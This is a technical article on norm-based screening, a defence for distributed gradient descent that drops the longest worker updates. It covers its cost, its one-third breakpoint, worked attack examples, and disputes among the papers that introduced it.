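# Norm-based screening against Byzantine workers in distributed gradient descent

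## Distributed gradient descent with workers that may send anything

Norm-based screening is a defence for distributed gradient descent, a common way to train one machine-learning model on many computers, when some of the computers may send wrong or hostile results. A central server receives one vector from each computer, discards the longest vectors and averages the others.

### Gradient descent on one machine and on many

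A model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A loss function F(θ) measures how badly the model fits its training data. The gradient ∇F(θ), also a vector of d numbers, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇F(θₜ)

Here t counts the rounds and η is the step size, or learning rate.

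In the distributed version, m workers hold n data points each, and worker i's loss Fᵢ is the average loss over its n points. In each round, the server broadcasts the current parameters θₜ to all the workers. Each worker computes the gradient of its own loss at θₜ and sends it back; the vector worker i sends, gᵢ, is its update. The server averages the m updates and takes a step with the result. Since the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, this is the same step that a single machine holding all mn data points would take. Workers often save time by estimating the gradient from a random sample of their points, which adds some sampling noise to honest updates.

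Most convergence guarantees depend on two constants that describe the shape of the loss. The smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient can change: between two points a distance r apart, it changes by at most L·r. The strong convexity constant λ sets a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upward, which ensures that it has a single lowest point. The ratio L/λ, called the condition number, is never below 1. For the bowl F = ½(100x² + y²), L is 100 and λ is 1, so the condition number is 100. This bowl is a long narrow valley, and a step short enough to avoid diverging across it makes very slow progress along it. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so they have no λ, and the usual guarantee is only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero.

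### One worker can dictate the average

Suppose that an attacker controls worker m and wants the average to come out as some vector U. The other workers send g₁, …, gₘ₋₁. The attacker sends gₘ = mU − (g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁), and then

(1/m)(g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁ + gₘ) = (1/m)(mU) = U.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every weighted sum in which no weight is zero, so choosing better fixed weights does not help. The server could give the bad worker zero weight, but only if it knew which worker that was.

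Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, and the nine honest workers all send 1. If the tenth sends −19, the average is −1, and the model takes a full step in the wrong direction. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because with 999 of them the attacker can send −1,999 and get the same result. An attacker who only wants to wreck the training does not need to know the honest updates precisely, since any sufficiently large vector dominates the sum. In all these cases the bad update is far longer than the honest ones, and norm-based screening exploits this difference.

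### Why faults and attacks share one model

The term "Byzantine" dates from 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described generals who communicate only by messenger, some of them traitors. They showed that with oral messages the loyal generals can agree on a plan only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Distributed training with a trusted server is easier in one respect, because every worker reports to the same server and so cannot send conflicting messages to different machines. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, note that the trusted server can be removed, provided that fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine.

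In distributed training, a Byzantine worker may send the server any message at all, while an honest worker follows the protocol and sends the true gradient of its own loss, possibly with sampling noise. *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) includes hardware faults, software bugs, stalled computations, crashes and unreliable channels in the Byzantine category, along with the malicious users who may turn up in federated learning, where devices such as phones train a shared model on data that stays on the device. *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) groups these errors together because each kind is hard to model separately and a malicious worker need not follow any of the models. A guarantee that holds against arbitrary messages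 covers all of these cases.

Assuming that a faulty worker may send anything is very cautious when faults are accidental. The best-studied present-day case is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without any error signal. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two. They trained identical models on fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and on a healthy partner for each. Some individual values inside the computation were wrong by factors of hundreds or far more, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded about 5% of the true gradient's length in any single training step.

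On some of the same machines, however, the loss spiked during fine-tuning, and in some cases the spikes ruined the model's weights. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults starting in one place could cause short spikes in the gradient's norm (its Euclidean length) and lasting divergence of the parameters. In the fault-injection experiments of *TrainSDC* (2026), frequent faults made unprotected training of two small language models diverge.

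The Byzantine model fits malicious workers best, and open training runs have made malice a practical concern. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet and let anyone with suitable hardware join. Their system rescales contributions relative to the median norm, so that no participant can dominate the sum with an abnormally large update. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, held a 40-day public training run on 330 contributed machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. With that much turnover, operators cannot rely on knowing each machine's owner to decide whether to trust it. A gatekeeper program in *Agora* checks each participant's software before letting the participant join.

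### What the adversary knows

The usual assumption is that Byzantine workers know everything. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, they know the server's rule for combining updates and what the honest workers are sending in the current round, and they may collude. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine, but designers commonly assume that it knows their number or an upper limit on it.

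Few real attackers would have this much information. Zhou and colleagues concede that attacks computed from all the honest gradients are harder to mount in practice than attacks that use only information from the captured machines. The strong assumption is still useful, because a defence that works under it does not depend on keeping anything secret.

The only form of misbehaviour that is easy to handle is a worker sending nothing. The rounds are synchronous, meaning the server waits for every worker's message before moving on, so it detects a missing message at once. Blanchard and colleagues treat the missing message as a vector of zeros. Liu and colleagues remove the worker and reduce the counts of workers and of possible Byzantine workers accordingly.

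### Aggregation rules and the terms for judging them

Since averaging is the weak point, the defences replace it with another aggregation rule, the function the server uses to turn the m updates into one vector R. Norm-based screening is one such rule. The server then steps as before: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηR. With Byzantine workers present, the average loss over all workers is no longer meaningful, so the goal becomes minimising the average loss of the honest workers alone.

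| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | number of workers |
| f | number of Byzantine workers |
| α = f/m | Byzantine fraction |
| β | fraction of updates that norm-based screening discards |
| n | data points per worker |
| d | number of parameters, and so of entries in each update |
| L, λ | smoothness and strong convexity constants |

The breakpoint of a rule, which many papers call the "breakdown point", is the smallest Byzantine fraction α at which its guarantee fails. A single Byzantine worker is enough to break plain averaging, so its breakpoint is 1/m. Even below its breakpoint, a rule may not reach the exact minimum. The error floor is the lowest error the rule guarantees, however long training runs. A floor appears when honest updates differ from one another, because a Byzantine worker can then send a wrong update that looks like normal variation among honest ones.

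Honest workers' gradients differ partly because of sampling noise and partly because of heterogeneity, the differences that arise when workers hold different data. Larger samples reduce only the sampling noise. If one hospital's patients are older than another's, for example, the two gradients disagree even if both hospitals compute them perfectly. Zhou and colleagues describe the two extremes. If all workers hold the same data, the honest gradients are identical and a bad one stands out. If the honest gradients all point in very different directions, there is nothing to compare a suspicious gradient with, and no aggregation rule can help.

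Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure heterogeneity with two constants, G and B. Take the squared distance of each honest worker's gradient from the honest average and average these over the honest workers. At every θ, the result must be at most

G² + B²‖∇F(θ)‖²,

where F is now the average honest loss and ‖·‖ is the norm. G covers disagreement that remains even at the minimum, and B covers disagreement that grows with the gradient. Earlier work mostly used G alone, and a tiny example shows why that is too little. Let two workers fit a line with one parameter θ, and let their data give them the gradients θ and 0. The average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does, so no fixed G can bound it. Allouah and colleagues also tie B to the condition number. If the local losses are convex, B² = 2L_max/λ − 1 is always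 large enough, L_max being the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss. A badly conditioned problem therefore leaves room for much more heterogeneity than a well-conditioned one.

### Why no rule survives half

No aggregation rule that uses only the workers' updates can tolerate a Byzantine fraction of one half or more. Liu and colleagues prove this with two workers, one of them Byzantine, and a single parameter. The honest worker's loss has its minimum at x₁. In every round, the Byzantine worker behaves exactly as an honest worker would if its loss had the same shape but its minimum at another point, x₂. The server cannot tell which worker is honest, so a deterministic algorithm must give the same answer in either case. If the algorithm guaranteed an answer within some distance ε of the honest minimum, that answer would have to lie within ε of both x₁ and x₂. The attacker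 can make this impossible by placing x₂ more than 2ε from x₁. This works for any ε, so the algorithm cannot guarantee any finite bound on its error.

The same thing happens when m workers split into two equal groups. Randomisation does not help the server either. A randomised algorithm has the same distribution of answers in both situations, so it fails at least half the time in at least one of them.

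The ceiling on the share of Byzantine workers applies only when the server has nothing but the updates. Zhou and colleagues point to schemes that give the server a small clean dataset to check each update against. These can recover the right direction even when more than half of the workers are Byzantine. The Covenant-72B run used something similar, with a validator that measured how much each contribution lowered the loss on small batches of data. But clean reference data is not always available, particularly when the data is private and scattered over users' devices.

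Heterogeneity lowers the Byzantine fraction α that any algorithm can tolerate. Allouah and colleagues proved that the limit is 1/(2 + B²), which equals one half only when B is zero. Their construction has three groups of workers. A left group of f workers has a steep loss with its minimum at a point z, and a right group of f workers has an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0. The m − 2f workers in the middle also have their minimum at 0, but their loss is nearly flat, so they barely affect where the total loss is lowest. The server cannot tell which of the two steep groups is Byzantine. The honest minimum is near z if the right group is Byzantine, and at 0 if the left group is. The flatter the middle loss, the farther away z can be, and B restricts how flat that loss may get. Once α reaches 1/(2 + B²), B no longer restricts the flatness, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

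Below the limit an error floor remains. For strongly convex losses, the gap between the loss that any algorithm can guarantee and the best honest loss is at least

(G²/8λ) · α / (1 − (2 + B²)α).

With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples this floor.

Allouah and colleagues also tested for the reduced limit on the Byzantine fraction in an experiment. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that sent reversed gradients. They tried four well-known aggregation rules, but not norm-based screening, and mixed every update with its nearest neighbours before applying each rule. All four failed once the Byzantine fraction went above a quarter, the limit the formula gives for B² = 2.

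## Ranking updates by norm and averaging the rest

Under norm-based screening, the server decides which updates to keep from their lengths alone, without regard to where they point. In each round it goes through five steps:

1. It computes the norm ‖gᵢ‖ of each of the m updates, the square root of the sum of the squares of the d entries.
2. It sorts the updates from shortest to longest, breaking ties arbitrarily. Write g₍₁₎ for the shortest and g₍ₘ₎ for the longest.
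3. It discards the βm longest updates. The operator chooses β beforehand, so that βm is a whole number.
4. It averages the k = (1 − β)m updates that are left: R = (g₍₁₎ + … + g₍ₖ₎)/k.
5. It takes the step θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηR and broadcasts the new parameters.

The server keeps no record from one round to the next. A worker whose update it discards stays in the system, and the server ranks that worker's next update like any other.

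Some versions of the rule add up the surviving updates instead of averaging them. The sum of k updates points in the same direction as their average but is k times longer, so the step size has to be k times smaller to match. With 40 workers and 8 updates discarded, a step size of 0.01 applied to the sum is equivalent to a step size of 0.32 applied to the average.

### Seven updates, two of them Byzantine

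Suppose that five honest workers train a model with two parameters and send these updates:

| Honest update | Norm |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.20 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.02 |
| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.95 |

Their average is (1, 0), which the server would use if it could identify the honest workers. With two Byzantine workers added, m = 7 and f = 2, and the server sets β = 2/7.

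If both Byzantine workers send (−10, 0), the plain average of all seven updates is about (−2.14, 0), which points in the opposite direction from the correct step and is more than twice as long. Screening removes both bad updates because they are by far the longest, and the average of the rest is exactly (1, 0).

If both attackers send (−0.9, 0) instead, their updates are the two shortest of the seven. The server discards (1.2, 0) and (1, 0.2), both honest, and averages the other five to get (0.2, −0.04). The model still moves in roughly the right direction, but only about a fifth as far as it should. Screening does worse than no defence, because the plain average would have been (0.46, 0). The attackers' updates enter the average and also push out the longest honest updates.

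A vector of zeros has the smallest possible norm, so the server always keeps it. If the server counts each missing message as zeros, two silent workers in the example bring the result down to (0.56, −0.04). If it instead removes them from the round and lowers f to match, as Liu, Gupta and Vaidya do, the result is (1, 0).

### Cost

Computing the norms takes O(md) operations, because the server squares and adds all d entries of each of the m updates. Sorting the m norms takes O(m log m), and averaging the remaining updates takes O(md). The total is O(m(d + log m)).

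In practice d is so large that sorting adds little to the running time. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning*, trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 40 workers. At that size, computing the norms takes about 17 million squarings per round, while sorting them takes a couple of hundred comparisons. Plain averaging already takes O(md) time, so screening adds little more than a constant factor. Screening is fast because the server compares updates only by length, not entry by entry. It was the fastest of the five rules that Gupta and colleagues timed.

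The original version of the algorithm, in Gupta and Vaidya's *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019), also keeps the parameters inside a fixed bounded region by moving them back to its nearest point whenever an update takes them outside. This projection can take far more computation. For a region with flat faces in general position, the paper puts it at O(d³) operations, which is impractical for a neural network. For a box, the server only has to trim each parameter to its allowed range, which takes O(d) operations. The projection is separate from the screening, and the 2020 version for neural networks omits it.

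### A threshold set by the other workers

The cutoff in each round is the largest norm among the updates kept, so it depends on what the workers send. Gupta and Vaidya contrast their rule with two earlier uses of norm limits in machine learning, one to stop gradients from exploding in recurrent neural networks and the other to protect the privacy of training data. In both cases the limit is a constant that someone has to choose carefully in advance.

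A constant limit is a poor defence against Byzantine workers because honest gradients change size during training. Suppose the server in the example discards every update longer than 2. It keeps all five honest updates and discards (−10, 0). Later in training, the honest updates may be a hundred times shorter, with an average of (0.01, 0). The two Byzantine workers can then send (−2, 0) each and stay within the limit. The average becomes about (−0.56, 0), which is 56 times as long as the honest average and points in the opposite direction. Ranking would have removed both Byzantine updates. A constant limit can also be too low. If the honest updates are a hundred times longer at the start of training, the server discards them all.

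Ranking adapts the norm threshold to the size of the updates without any tuning. If every update grows or shrinks by the same factor, the order stays the same, so the server discards the same workers' updates and the result changes by that factor. Gupta and colleagues call this adaptive threshold critical to the rule's tolerance of faults.

The relative threshold also guarantees that, if β is at least α, no surviving update is longer than the longest honest one, whatever the Byzantine workers send. If the server discards an honest update, every survivor is at most as long as that update, because the server discards the longest updates first. If it discards only Byzantine updates, it must discard all of them, since there are only αm and it discards βm, so every survivor is honest.

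By the same counting, when β = α, for each Byzantine update that survives, the rule discards an honest update that is at least as long. This limits the length of the surviving Byzantine updates but not their direction, which is why the Byzantine update (−0.9, 0) works so well in the example.

Gupta and Vaidya's convergence argument relies on every surviving update being no longer than some honest one. They assume that all the honest losses have their minimum at the same point θ*, so all the honest gradients are zero there. Every surviving update must then be zero too, and the parameters stay at θ* once they reach it. Away from θ*, smoothness limits the norm of each honest gradient to L times the distance from θ*, so the same limit applies to any surviving Byzantine update. The pull of the honest survivors toward θ* also grows with the distance, and it outweighs the Byzantine updates if f/m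 is small enough.

With heterogeneous data or noisy gradients, the norm cutoff stays above zero even at the minimum of the honest workers' loss, so attackers can still pass the screen with nonzero updates that keep the error from reaching zero.

### One rule, several names

Researchers have published the rule under at least four names, for somewhat different problems.

Gupta and Vaidya called this method norm filtering. They studied distributed linear regression, in which each worker holds some data points and responses and the server must find the one parameter vector that fits all the honest data. They wanted a method that would recover this vector exactly from noiseless data, whatever distribution the data came from. Earlier work on Byzantine workers had mostly assumed that all workers draw their data from a common distribution. Gupta and Vaidya also allowed for slow workers. If an update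 does not arrive in time, the server reuses that worker's last one, and their convergence result still holds as long as the delays of honest workers are bounded.

They tested the rule on a small problem with six workers, two parameters and one data point per worker. One worker was Byzantine and knew everything, including the correct parameter values. In each round it sent a vector pointing from the current parameters towards the correct values. Because the server subtracts updates, this pushed the parameters directly away from the correct values. The vector's norm equalled the second-largest honest norm, so that it would pass the filter. The parameters still converged to the correct values, whichever of the six workers was Byzantine. When the Byzantine worker sent random vectors instead, plain gradient descent often diverged and the filtered version converged. The first experiment is more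 informative because it used the kind of attack that the rule handles worst. However, one Byzantine worker in six was just within the limit that their theorem set for this data, so convergence was expected.

In the same year, Ghosh and colleagues introduced norm-based thresholding as part of a method for workers that compress their updates to save bandwidth. Their journal version, published in September 2021, does not cite norm filtering. They assumed that all workers draw data from one distribution, and they covered non-convex losses. They argued that Byzantine workers sending very long updates stand out and are removed by the server, and that those sending updates of ordinary length cannot do much harm because they are a minority. The seven-update example supports the first claim but not the second, since two of the seven workers were enough to remove four-fifths of the progress.

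In 2020, Gupta, Liu and Vaidya renamed the rule comparative gradient elimination (CGE), because it compares the norms with one another. They replaced exact gradients with noisy ones that workers compute from random samples of their data, and assumed only that this noise has bounded variance. They also found that having the server rank a running average of each worker's recent updates, instead of only the latest one, can notably improve the results.

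The same research group kept the name CGE. Liu and colleagues used CGE for losses whose minima agree only approximately. *Impact of Redundancy on Resilience in Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2022) applies the rule when the server uses only some of the workers' updates in a round. The server ranks the updates it has and still discards f of them.

The name norm-based screening comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used it in an October 2022 preprint and in the 2024 journal version. They credit earlier papers with applying the idea to gradients and to Newton updates, which also use the curvature of the loss. They thought the rule had received too little attention, partly because nobody had stated its robustness as a separate theorem.

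| Name | Source | Gradients | What the server does with the survivors | Updates discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm filtering | Gupta and Vaidya | exact | adds them | f |
| Norm-based thresholding | Ghosh and colleagues | compressed | averages them | βm, with α ≤ β < ½ |
| Comparative gradient elimination | Gupta and colleagues | noisy | adds them | f |
| Norm-based screening | Zhou and colleagues | exact, for a loss that allows for shifts in the data | averages them | βm, with β ≥ α |

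### Choosing β

All four versions require the server to know f or an upper bound on it. If β is smaller than α, the guarantee on lengths no longer holds, because the Byzantine workers can all send very large updates and the server will keep some of them. If β is larger than α, the guarantee holds, but the server discards honest updates it could have used. The seven updates, for which the right answer is always (1, 0), show both effects.

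| Updates discarded | Both Byzantine workers send (−10, 0) | Both send (−0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2.14, 0) | (0.46, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.83, 0) | (0.33, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.04) |
| 3 | (0.95, 0) | (0, −0.05) |

When Byzantine workers send long updates, discarding one too few does severe damage, while discarding one too many does little harm. When they send short updates, the server discards only honest ones, so each extra discard makes matters worse. With three discarded, progress in the right direction stops.

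Ghosh and colleagues tested wrong guesses of the number of Byzantine workers on a larger scale. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to classify handwritten digits, using 200 workers, 40 of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers added Gaussian noise to their gradients, and the server discarded 30, 40 or 50 updates per round. Discarding 30 gave clearly poor results, but they report no comparable harm from discarding 50.

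This fits the column for long updates. The noise had a variance of 10 in each entry, and a network of this size has roughly 794,000 weights, so the noise alone gave each bad update a length of about 2,800. When the server discarded 30 updates, ten bad ones remained among the 170 it averaged. When it discarded 50, it lost only ten of the 160 honest updates. Because the bad updates were long, the test provides little evidence about guessing too high when attackers send short ones. It probably also understates the danger of guessing too low, because independent noise from ten workers partly cancels out, whereas ten colluding workers could all send updates in the same direction.

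From this test, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that if the number of Byzantine workers is unknown, it is safe to discard more than half of the updates. This conflicts with their own theorems, which require the discarded fraction β to be below one half, and it is bad advice when Byzantine workers send short updates, which the screening keeps. With 40 Byzantine workers out of 200, if the server discards 40 updates, Byzantine workers can supply at most 40 of the remaining 160, or 25%. If it discards 100, they can supply 40%, and if it discards 120, they can supply half.

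Discarding slightly more updates than there are Byzantine workers is easier to justify. In their regression experiments, Ghosh and colleagues discarded 12 updates when there were 10 Byzantine workers and 22 when there were 20. The extra discards help when an honest worker sends an unusually long update. Suppose the honest update (1.2, 0) in the example were (50, 0). With two discards, one Byzantine worker can send (−100, 0) as a decoy while the other sends (−49, 0). The server removes the decoy and the long honest update, keeps (−49, 0), and returns about (−9, 0). With three discards, it also removes (−49, 0) and returns (0.95, 0).

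If the server discards s more updates than there are Byzantine workers, any Byzantine update that survives is at most as long as the (s + 1)th longest honest one. Discarding one or two extra updates therefore keeps one or two honest outliers from setting this limit, while discarding many more mostly gives Byzantine workers a larger share of the average.

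## How far Byzantine workers can pull the screened average

If the server discards at least as many updates as there are Byzantine workers, no surviving update is longer than the longest honest one. Zhou and colleagues used this fact to bound how far the screened average R can be from the target vector, normally the true gradient.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem assumes that β ≥ α and α ≤ ½. Pick any vector S with d entries, and let Δ be the largest distance ‖gᵢ − S‖ from an honest update to S. Then, whatever the Byzantine workers send,

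‖R − S‖ ≤ (2α/(1 − β)) ‖S‖ + Δ.

The server does not need S as an input, since S is only a reference point for the analysis. The inequality holds for any m vectors, so it requires no assumptions about the data or the distribution of the honest updates.

To prove it, it is enough to bound each survivor's distance from S, because R − S is the average of gᵢ − S over the survivors, and the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths.

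1. An honest survivor is at most Δ from S, by the definition of Δ.
2. A Byzantine survivor is at most ‖gᵢ‖ + ‖S‖ from S. Its length ‖gᵢ‖ is at most that of the longest honest update, which in turn is at most ‖S‖ + Δ. The Byzantine survivor is therefore at most Δ + 2‖S‖ from S.
3. Every survivor adds at most Δ to the average distance, and each Byzantine survivor adds up to 2‖S‖ more. At most αm of the (1 − β)m survivors are Byzantine, so the extra amounts average out to at most 2‖S‖ · αm/((1 − β)m), which is the first term of the bound.

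Zhou and colleagues credit a similar inequality to an earlier conference paper by Ghosh and co-authors, where it is one step in a longer derivation.

### Checking it on seven updates

In the seven-update example, α and β are both 2/7, so the coefficient 2α/(1 − β) is 0.8. The honest average S is (1, 0), which has length 1. The honest update farthest from S is (0.9, −0.3), at a distance of about 0.32. The bound is therefore about 0.8 × 1 + 0.32 = 1.12. When both Byzantine workers send (−0.9, 0), the server computes (0.2, −0.04), which is about 0.80 from S.

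The attackers could do slightly better if both sent an update that points almost exactly the wrong way and is just shorter than the honest update (1, 0.2), whose length is about 1.02. Both would then survive, along with the three shortest honest updates, and the error would rise to about 0.85. No pair of Byzantine updates does more damage, because the server would discard at least one of any longer pair.

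The remaining gap between 0.85 and 1.12 arises because the proof treats every survivor as if it were as far from S as the farthest honest update, and as if all these errors pointed the same way. An error longer than S could reverse the step, so the bound of 1.12 does not guarantee that the model moves in the right direction, even though no attack on these seven updates can reverse the step.

### What the two terms depend on

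Now let S be the true gradient ∇F(θ). The first term is proportional to the length of S, so it shrinks as training approaches a minimum. This term overstates the damage from attackers who send very long updates, because the error is at most Δ if screening removes all of their updates.

The second term, Δ, does not shrink with the gradient, and it depends on the honest worker whose update is farthest from the honest mean. If 99 of 100 honest workers send the same update and the other sends one 10 units away, the average squared distance from the honest mean is about 1, but Δ is 9.9.

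The theorem's bound overstates the harm that one such outlier can do, because it counts the distance Δ for every survivor. When β = α, each Byzantine survivor displaces an honest update at least as long, so a single long honest update lets at most one long Byzantine update survive. In the earlier example with an honest outlier at (50, 0), the bound for S = (1, 0) is 49.8, but the output of about (−9, 0) is only about 10 away from S, though that is still enough to reverse the step.

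The size of Δ depends on the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that no data point's gradient is more than σ from the average over all points, which makes Δ at most σ when workers compute their gradients exactly. Some σ must work for any one θ, since there are finitely many data points. But their convergence theorems use the same σ in every round, and in the earlier example of two workers fitting a line, the differences grow without limit as θ does. They also point out that σ is the same whether the workers hold similar or very different data, so their theory may miss the practical effect of heterogeneity.

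Ghosh and colleagues instead assume that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. Each honest gradient is then an average over n points from that distribution, and Δ is of order d/√n with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Their way of counting also gives a finer bound. They start with the sum over all the honest workers, subtract the honest updates that the server discarded, and add the Byzantine ones that it kept. When workers send their gradients uncompressed, the error is at most

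(2α/(1 − β)) ‖∇F‖ + ((α + β)/(1 − β)) Δ + ((1 − α)/(1 − β)) e,

where e is the distance from the average of all the honest updates to the true gradient. Sampling errors partly cancel in that average, so e is usually much smaller than Δ. With α = β = 0.1, the weight on Δ is about 0.22, compared with 1 in the bound of Zhou and colleagues. With no Byzantine workers and nothing discarded, only e remains, as it should, while the simpler bound still contains all of Δ. On the seven updates, where e is zero, the finer bound gives 1.05.

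### Why the limit is one third

The first term of the bound cannot be improved, and an attack that reaches it exactly also gives the breakpoint of the rule. Suppose that all the honest workers send the same gradient g and all the Byzantine workers send −g, shortened by a hair so that they rank ahead of the honest updates. The server discards βm updates, all of them honest. The survivors are αm Byzantine updates and (1 − α − β)m honest ones, and their sum is

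(1 − α − β)m g − αm g = (1 − 2α − β)m g.

Dividing by the number of survivors gives R = (1 − 2α/(1 − β)) g. The distance from R to g is 2α/(1 − β) times the length of g. This equals the bound because Δ is zero.

The model moves in the right direction only if 2α + β is below 1. Since β must be at least α, this requires α < 1/3. The table gives R as a multiple of g, with β = α for screening.

| Byzantine fraction α | Screening | Plain average |
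|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 33⅓% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40% | −0.33 | 0.20 |

Training stops when exactly one third of the workers are Byzantine. With nine workers, for example, the server keeps three copies of g and three of −g, which average to zero. Above one third, the updates increase the loss. Plain averaging does better than screening against this attack at every α, although a single very long update would ruin the plain average.

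The attack works because the server discards only honest updates, so Byzantine workers can supply most of the updates it keeps even when they are a minority of all workers. At α = β = 1/3, they supply half of the updates it keeps.

Discarding extra updates lowers the limit further. A server that discards 40% of the updates can tolerate a Byzantine fraction below 30%, and one that discards half can tolerate a fraction below 25%.

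Below the limit, the bound guarantees progress when the honest workers agree. If the loss is smooth with constant L and the step size is 1/L, one round of training satisfies

F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − (1/2L) (‖∇F(θₜ)‖² − ‖R − ∇F(θₜ)‖²).

The loss falls whenever the error in R is shorter than the true gradient. When Δ is zero, this holds if 2α/(1 − β) is below 1, the same condition that the attack gives. One third is therefore the exact breakpoint when the honest workers agree. For strongly convex losses, some convergence theorems impose a stricter limit that depends on the condition number.

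Disagreement among honest workers lowers the limit. If the worst honest distance Δ grows in proportion to the gradient, as B′‖∇F‖, the bound guarantees progress only if 2α/(1 − β) + B′ is below 1. Once B′ reaches 1, the bound does not guarantee progress even with no Byzantine workers.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the failure with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Number the honest updates g₅ to g₁₀ from longest to shortest, and let all four Byzantine workers send −g₉. With β = 0.4, the server discards g₅, g₆, g₇ and g₈, and computes

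R = (−4g₉ + g₉ + g₁₀)/6 = (−3g₉ + g₁₀)/6.

Because the norm of g₁₀ is at most that of g₉, g₁₀ cannot outweigh −3g₉, so R always points against g₉. The attack can work even when the honest updates differ. If the attackers do this in every round, training does not converge to the right answer.

### The dispute over one half

Zhou and colleagues wrote that all earlier work using norm-based screening put its breakpoint at one half, and they listed four papers, each with Ghosh as first author. They presented their own figure of one third as new.

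Ghosh and colleagues assume that α is below ½. In an appendix, they report that the method fails when half of the workers are Byzantine, and they describe this as a theoretical limit on robustness.

Their own proof, however, gives a lower threshold for α. Their key lemma bounds the error by (√(1 − δ) + 2α)/(1 − β) times the true gradient, plus noise terms, where δ measures how faithfully workers compress their updates and equals 1 when they do not compress. In that case the coefficient is 2α/(1 − β), the same one that Zhou and colleagues use. The convergence proof requires it to be below 1, so α must again be below one third.

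The main theorem is even stricter, because it includes a condition on δ that also involves α and β. With no compression and β = α, the condition holds only if

1 − 6α + 10α² − 4α³ > 0,

which, for α below one half, means α < 1 − 1/√2, or about 29.3%. For the version of the method that uses error feedback, in which each worker adds the part of its update lost in compression to its next one, the corresponding condition works out at just under 19%. No theorem in the paper guarantees convergence with, say, 35% of the workers Byzantine.

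Ghosh and colleagues tested the method beyond the range of their theorems, and it often converged with 40% of the workers Byzantine. The attackers in those tests added Gaussian noise to their gradients, trained on altered labels, or sent −0.9 times their own gradient. None of them adjusted the length of their updates to those of the honest workers. Large random noise makes updates long, so the server discards them whether they make up 10% of the total or 40%.

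The reversed gradients are a more serious test. If all the honest gradients were identical, sending −0.9g would reverse the step once α passed about 34.5%. Ghosh and colleagues report convergence under this attack with 33% Byzantine workers for a neural network, which is below that threshold, and with 40% for linear regression, which is above it. In the regression, each worker held only 20 data points for a model with 1,000 parameters, so the honest gradients differed. The server therefore probably discarded some Byzantine updates as well as honest ones, whereas the worst-case calculation assumes it discards only honest ones.

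The claim that the one-third limit was new is only partly right. In 2019, Gupta and Vaidya assumed at the outset that fewer than half of the workers were Byzantine, but their first convergence theorem requires a smaller fraction that never exceeds one third, as they noted. Their second theorem, which assumes that any m − 2f honest workers hold enough data to determine the answer, has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues do not cite Gupta and Vaidya's paper.

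These earlier conditions guaranteed convergence below a certain fraction of Byzantine workers but did not show whether the rule fails above it. The counterexample with ten workers shows that it can fail, and the calculation with identical gradients puts the threshold for failure at exactly one third. Zhou and colleagues also dropped the assumption of strong convexity.

Zhou and colleagues tested the limit by training a spam classifier with 20 workers that held similar data. Screening performed steadily with up to six Byzantine workers (30%). With seven (35%), it performed much worse when the attackers computed their gradients from flipped labels, treating spam as legitimate and legitimate email as spam. This attack resembles sending −g. In the experiment's logistic model, flipping the labels exactly reverses the gradient when all parameters are zero, because the model then rates every email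 as equally likely to be spam or not.

In an experiment where each worker had either only spam or only legitimate email, the performance of screening fell quickly once the Byzantine fraction passed about 20%. In the worst case, the rule can tolerate at most one third Byzantine workers, and the practical limit can be well below that when workers have very different data.

### A standard test that screening fails

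Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, judge aggregation rules by (f, κ)-robustness, a property that their group introduced in 2023. Take any m vectors and any group of m − f of them, and let ḡ be the average of that group. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if its output R always satisfies

‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the group).

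The inequality has to hold for every group of m − f workers because any such group could be the honest one. κ is the rule's robustness coefficient, and a smaller κ means a more robust rule. No rule can have κ below f/(m − 2f), which is 1/3 when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all have finite coefficients.

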